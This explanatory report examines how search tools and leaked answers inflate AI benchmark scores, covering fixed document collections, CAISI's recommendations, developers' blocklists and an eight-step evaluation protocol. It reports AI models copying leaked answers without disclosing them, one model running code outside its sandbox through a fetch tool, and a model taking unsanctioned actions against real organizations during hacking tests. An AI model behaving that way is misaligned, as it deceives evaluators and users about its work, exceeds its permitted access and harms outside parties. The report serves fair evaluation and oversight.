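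The table also shows that a tool gap can be large without web access. GPT-5 gained 44 points from searching only the collection. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later reported an even larger gap on the same questions. The model behind Tongyi Deep Research scored 4.6% without tools and 80.1% with them. Neither gap can come from leaked answers unless the collection itself contains copies of the test.

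The collection does not protect against memorized answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp, because they answered about 20% and 26% of the questions without search, while most other models answered only a few percent. *LiveBrowseComp* used this collection for its evidence-removal experiment, with all the supporting documents taken out.

Subtracting the fixed-collection score from the live-web score does not measure the gain from leakage, because the fixed collection is also easier to search. It is small, is certain to contain the evidence and leaves out most of the web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search on the live web and 70.1% with the better retriever on the fixed collection, so the subtraction would give a gain of minus 10 points.

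### Newer results and larger collections

The surrounding software can change a model's score substantially. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) kept GPT-5 and the basic retriever but adjusted the retriever's settings for long documents. They also let the model browse up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and gave it a separate tool for reading documents. GPT-5's score rose from 58.3% (the original 55.9% run, rescored by a different grader) to 74.6%, slightly higher than the earlier result with the better retriever. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% with the same setup.

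In November 2026, Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three agent programs that all searched the same index of passages. It scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. Hsu and colleagues had reported 73.3% for the same model with their own program, the basic retriever and a five-minute limit per question. The scores differ by as much as 21.6 points even though the questions and documents were the same. A fixed collection makes a fair comparison possible, but the evaluator still has to use the same retriever, agent program and limits for every model.

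Scores near 95% also leave the test little room to distinguish the best systems. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CMASS* that a small collection of documents assembled around the questions is a limited test in any case, because a method that works on it may not work on a larger scale. They moved questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other tests to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia had assembled to train models, without these questions in mind.

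A drawback of the larger collection is that it may not contain the evidence. The new test includes only 80 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and the researchers had to alter more than half of those. On these 80, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% without search and 85.0% with it. Across all four tests, it got 34 of 423 questions wrong with search, but it could answer 32 of those 34 when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the supporting documents. So the strongest model they tested still failed mainly because it didn't find the evidence or didn't see it clearly enough.

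Vuong and colleagues measured a score of 68.4% for GPT-5.4 on an earlier set of 57 questions over the same collection, compared with 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus. The questions differ, so the larger collection may not explain the whole drop.

Any fixed collection leaves out part of a search agent's usual work, such as handling changing pages, interactive sites and images. A high score on such a collection shows that a model can find and combine written evidence, but is a weaker indication of how well the model would do on the live web.

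### New questions and questions without answers yet

The surest way to keep an answer off the web is to ask about something that hasn't happened yet. El Lahib and colleagues mention two forecasting tests that do this, ForecastBench and FutureX. No page can contain the answer when the model makes its forecast, so the model can search freely. But the evaluator has to wait for the outcome, sometimes for months.

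Tests built from recent facts give results at once, but they start to age as soon as somebody publishes the questions. Developers therefore have to keep writing new editions, which may be easier or harder than the last. If a model scores 50% on a spring edition and a newer model scores 55% on the autumn edition, the newer model is not necessarily better, because the autumn questions may have been easier.

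The usual remedy is to run the older model on the new edition too. If it scores 42% on the autumn questions, the newer model is 13 points ahead, not 5. This works only while the older model is still available and its search tool hasn't changed much. Small editions also give imprecise scores. With 49 questions, as in one month of ArXivMath, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

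Scores from tests on the live web aren't comparable over time, even if the questions stay the same. Pages and search rankings change, so the same agent can get a different score a year later. A fixed collection of pages avoids this, but its questions get old and may end up in training data. An evaluator could use a fixed collection to compare models over the years, and a small set of new questions to check whether those scores are still believable.

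### CAISI's recommendations to test developers

Besides technical protections, CAISI recommends that a benchmark come with a public description of what the model may use, including whether it has internet access, and of the rules the prompt should contain. CAISI learned this from running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference only by reading the transcripts they had posted.

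The rules should forbid exactly what the evaluator intends to penalize. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities, CAISI originally told models not to look up details of the vulnerability and to use only the files they were given. Taken literally, this ruled out downloading the program's source code, which human security researchers often do. The new prompt allows the source code but forbids published analyses and exploits. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the tool CAISI used to review the transcripts.

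Developers should supply the intended solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format so that automated reviewers can recognize shortcuts. But posting the solutions publicly would leak the answers, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request or making them harder for automated programs to collect.

Finally, CAISI encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or at least those for a representative part of the test if the rest must stay private. Public logs allowed outsiders to check afterwards how far the project-history leak had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard. But public logs can also put questions and answers back on the web, as Han and colleagues warned, so evaluators have reason to restrict access to logs just as they would to solutions.

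## How to run and report a fair test with tools

Someone must decide what the model may look up before an evaluator can block leaks or audit transcripts. Many programmers object to calling it "cheating" when a model finds an existing solution, because they do the same at work every day. An employer wants a working program and rarely minds where the fix came from. These programmers also say that an evaluator who leaves a search tool on and then forbids the model to use it has designed a bad test.

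The opposing argument is that a copied answer doesn't measure what the test was built to measure. Han and colleagues point out that people who write tests like HLE may search the web themselves, but write new questions to make a model reason, and that the scoring doesn't measure how well it searches. They recommend testing search agents on benchmarks made for search, such as BrowseComp, and caution against using tests designed for offline models to judge what a model can do online.

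Whether a test should let an AI agent look up published answers depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a company is choosing an agent to maintain old servers and wants to know how many known security holes it can fix. The software's makers have already published patches for most of them, and the agent will be able to download these on the job. The test should allow this too, because a ban would make the agent look less useful than it is.

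A government institute might use hacking challenges to estimate whether a model could break into systems that nobody has broken into before. Submitting a flag from a published walkthrough is no evidence of that ability, so counting it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The model should still be able to read manuals and look up general techniques, since a real attacker could.

Even for a product whose customers can search the open web, the score with leaks blocked is usually the better guide, because customers rarely ask a question that somebody has already published, with its answer, as part of a test.

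Using an existing solution can also be acceptable if the model discloses where it came from. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks whose solution is already on the machine, for example in a newer release of a package, and checks whether the model tells the user where its answer came from. Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time.

The prompt should state the rule the evaluator has chosen. CAISI warns that if some models exploit ambiguous rules more than others, the scores will partly measure that difference. Its new prompt for CVE-Bench requires the model to exploit the vulnerability named in the task. If the model gets the required effect in another way, such as with a generic denial-of-service attack, the attempt counts as a failure. This rule suits claims about exploiting vulnerabilities, but it would be wrong for claims about taking a server down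 by any means.

### What developers disclose

When Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on HLE with tools, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed all the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong, according to a summary of the system card. The blocklist is in the card's appendix and matches parts of web addresses, according to *Section 8* of the summary.

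Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes much the same procedure, with Opus 5 as the reviewer. It includes a blocklist of 73 entries, up from a little over 20 for Opus 4.6 in February. The list covers the exam's own pages, apparent mirrors of Hugging Face, archive sites, and services such as Google's translation proxy that can show a blocked page under another address.

Anthropic also limited the page-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. A blocklist is little use if the tool is otherwise unrestricted. In internal testing, Anthropic had found that a model with such a tool could run its own JavaScript on public web services outside the sandbox and make any web request.

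With these precautions, Anthropic's with-tools score is close to B, the score with leaks blocked. It may be slightly too low, because Anthropic marks confirmed leaks wrong instead of re-running those questions, or too high if the blocklist and the reviewer both missed some leaks. The 4.1-point gap for Fable 5.1 is therefore mainly an estimate of the honest gain. Readers can't work out how much leaks would have added, because Anthropic doesn't describe a run without the blocklist or say how many answers it marked wrong because of leaks.

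Even Anthropic's own gaps are hard to compare. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, and the software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens so the model could keep going. Fable 5.1 ran without condensing and had the same limit, 1 million tokens, with and without tools, which makes its gap easier to interpret.

Of the other developers, Moonshot disclosed the most, reporting K2 Thinking's scores both with and without Hugging Face blocked. Google DeepMind mentioned a blocklist, and OpenAI reported only a with-tools score for GPT-6 Astra.

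The second-hand scores in the earlier table for xAI's Grok 4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came with little information about the test setup. The developers may have described their precautions elsewhere, but readers of such a table can't tell.

Comparison tables often mix these procedures. In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it generally takes other developers' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards. The Mythos Preview comparison puts Opus 4.6 at 53.1% with tools and GPT-5.4 at 52.1%. Leaks have raised some models' scores by more than one point, so this difference is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at the exam.

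### A protocol in eight steps

An evaluator who wants to separate honest gains from leaked answers needs three runs, an audit and some re-runs.

1. State the claim. Before any run, write down what the score is meant to show and what the model may look up.
2. Fix the tools and the computation. Use the same model version, questions, grader and token limit in every run. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic notes that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, which is as much as many tool gaps.
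3. Run the model without tools to get N. Leave the tools out of the prompt altogether, because describing a tool and then forbidding it can lower the score.
4. Run it with tools and with every known leak blocked to get B.
5. Run it with the same tools and the leaks open to get W.
6. Audit the transcripts of both runs with tools.
7. Re-run the flagged questions several times with the leaks open and several times with them blocked.
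8. Report all three scores and the differences between them, each with its margin of error.

Repeating a run many times may do little to make a score more precise. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and the standard error was still around 4 points. On about two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks would reduce it. When an evaluator compares two runs on the same tasks, that choice affects both scores, so the difference between them can be more precise than either score.

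### The protocol with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers hard research questions that have no published answer. The test has 2,000 public questions. The model may use search, page fetching and code, but not copies or discussions of the test. It has the same token limit in every run.

With the known leaks blocked, the model gets 986 questions right. The transcripts show that it still found leaked answers to 12 questions, on two sites missing from the blocklist. The evaluator blocks those sites and re-runs the 12 questions, and the total falls to 980.

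| Run | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools (N) | 800 | 40.0% ± 2.1 |
| With tools, leaks blocked (B) | 980 | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| With tools, leaks open (W) | 1,060 | 53.0% ± 2.2 |

The tool gap of 13 points then splits into its two parts.

| Difference | Measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| B − N | Honest gain | 9.0 ± 1.8 |
| W − B | Leakage gain | 4.0 ± 1.4 |
| W − N | Tool gap | 13.0 ± 1.9 |

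The 95% margin for each difference depends on how many answers changed between the two runs:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here n is the number of questions, and b and c count the answers that changed in each direction, as in McNemar's test. With the leaks open, 140 answers changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The margin is 1.96 × √(200 − 80²/2,000) / 2,000, or about 1.4 points. If the evaluator treated the two runs as separate samples instead of pairing them by question, the margin would be about 3.1 points.

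The audit gives a second estimate of the leakage gain. Reviewers confirm that the model saw leaked answers to 160 questions in the open run, so those leaks can have added at most 8 points. The evaluator re-runs these questions five times with the leaks open and five times with them blocked. The model averages 140 right with the leaks open and 68 with them blocked. The difference of 72 answers is 3.6 points, close to the 4.0 points from the full runs. A much larger figure from the full runs could have meant that the reviewers missed many leaks, or that the block removed legitimate sources for other questions.

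The evaluator should report 49.0% first, because the claim is about questions with no published answer. The 53.0% is a correct score for the model on this test when it can find leaked answers, but a reader who saw only that and the 40.0% would attribute 13 points to legitimate tool use instead of 9.

### What an outside reader needs

To check a published gap, somebody outside the company needs:

- the exact model version, and how the evaluator scored refusals
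- the set of questions, the number of runs and the number that failed for technical reasons
- the prompt, tools, token limits and blocked sources for each run
- the grader
- the number of transcripts that reviewers flagged and the number they confirmed, with a description of how they worked
- the scores before and after any corrections
- the result for each question in each run

Refusals and technical failures can change a score more than leaks do. In an independent test, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It ranked at or near the top of several tests when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

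In Han and colleagues' experiment, 121 of Sonar Deep Research's 2,500 HLE runs failed for technical reasons. Counting those runs as wrong instead of leaving them out would lower an accuracy of about 20% by about 1 point, twice the estimated gain from copies of the exam on Hugging Face.

Publishing the result for each question takes little work and reveals little about the test. A table of question numbers, with "right" or "wrong" for each run, would let outsiders calculate margins of error and compare two models on the same questions without seeing any question or answer.

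Developers who can't publish transcripts can publish other evidence. CAISI suggests sharing the test configuration and the method used to review transcripts. Han and colleagues propose that developers of commercial agents release transcript summaries, the filters they used, and the scores after filtering.

### Costs and objections

Three runs of a large test can be expensive. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on a broad set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At that price, running HLE's 2,500 questions would cost about $66,000 once and about $200,000 three times. Exam questions may well cost less than those tasks, especially without tools, because the model has no web pages to read.

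An evaluator can save money by using a random sample of questions. With 500 questions instead of 2,000, the leakage gain in the example would be 4.0 ± 2.7 points, which would be enough to show that leaks had raised the score, but not whether they had added 2 points or 6. Auditing the open run and re-running only the flagged questions can also be cheaper than a full blocked run, but it doesn't correct for any leaks the reviewers miss.

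Hacking tests with open internet access can harm people outside the test. In 9 of AISI's 43 runs of one hacking challenge, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard. An evaluator could instead put published walkthroughs inside a sealed sandbox for the open run and leave them out for the blocked one. This would measure how much the walkthroughs help, but not how often the model would find them online.

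Outsiders often can't follow the protocol with a commercial agent, because the company hides part of the transcript or offers no way to block particular sites. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) makes a similar complaint about the launch page for Claude Opus 5.5. Maier does not call the page dishonest, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its comparison.

Private questions don't fully solve this problem, because a tester has to send them to the company that runs the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because of Anthropic's data-retention requirement. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

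Publishing more can also spread the answers. Han and colleagues accepted this risk for their own logs because they judged full disclosure essential. They told Perplexity about their findings before publishing. A published blocklist carries a similar risk because people can use it to find the answers.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores, the audit counts and the results for each question, and to give transcripts and blocklists only to researchers who ask for them. But a developer can then refuse to share the transcripts with the people most likely to find a mistake.
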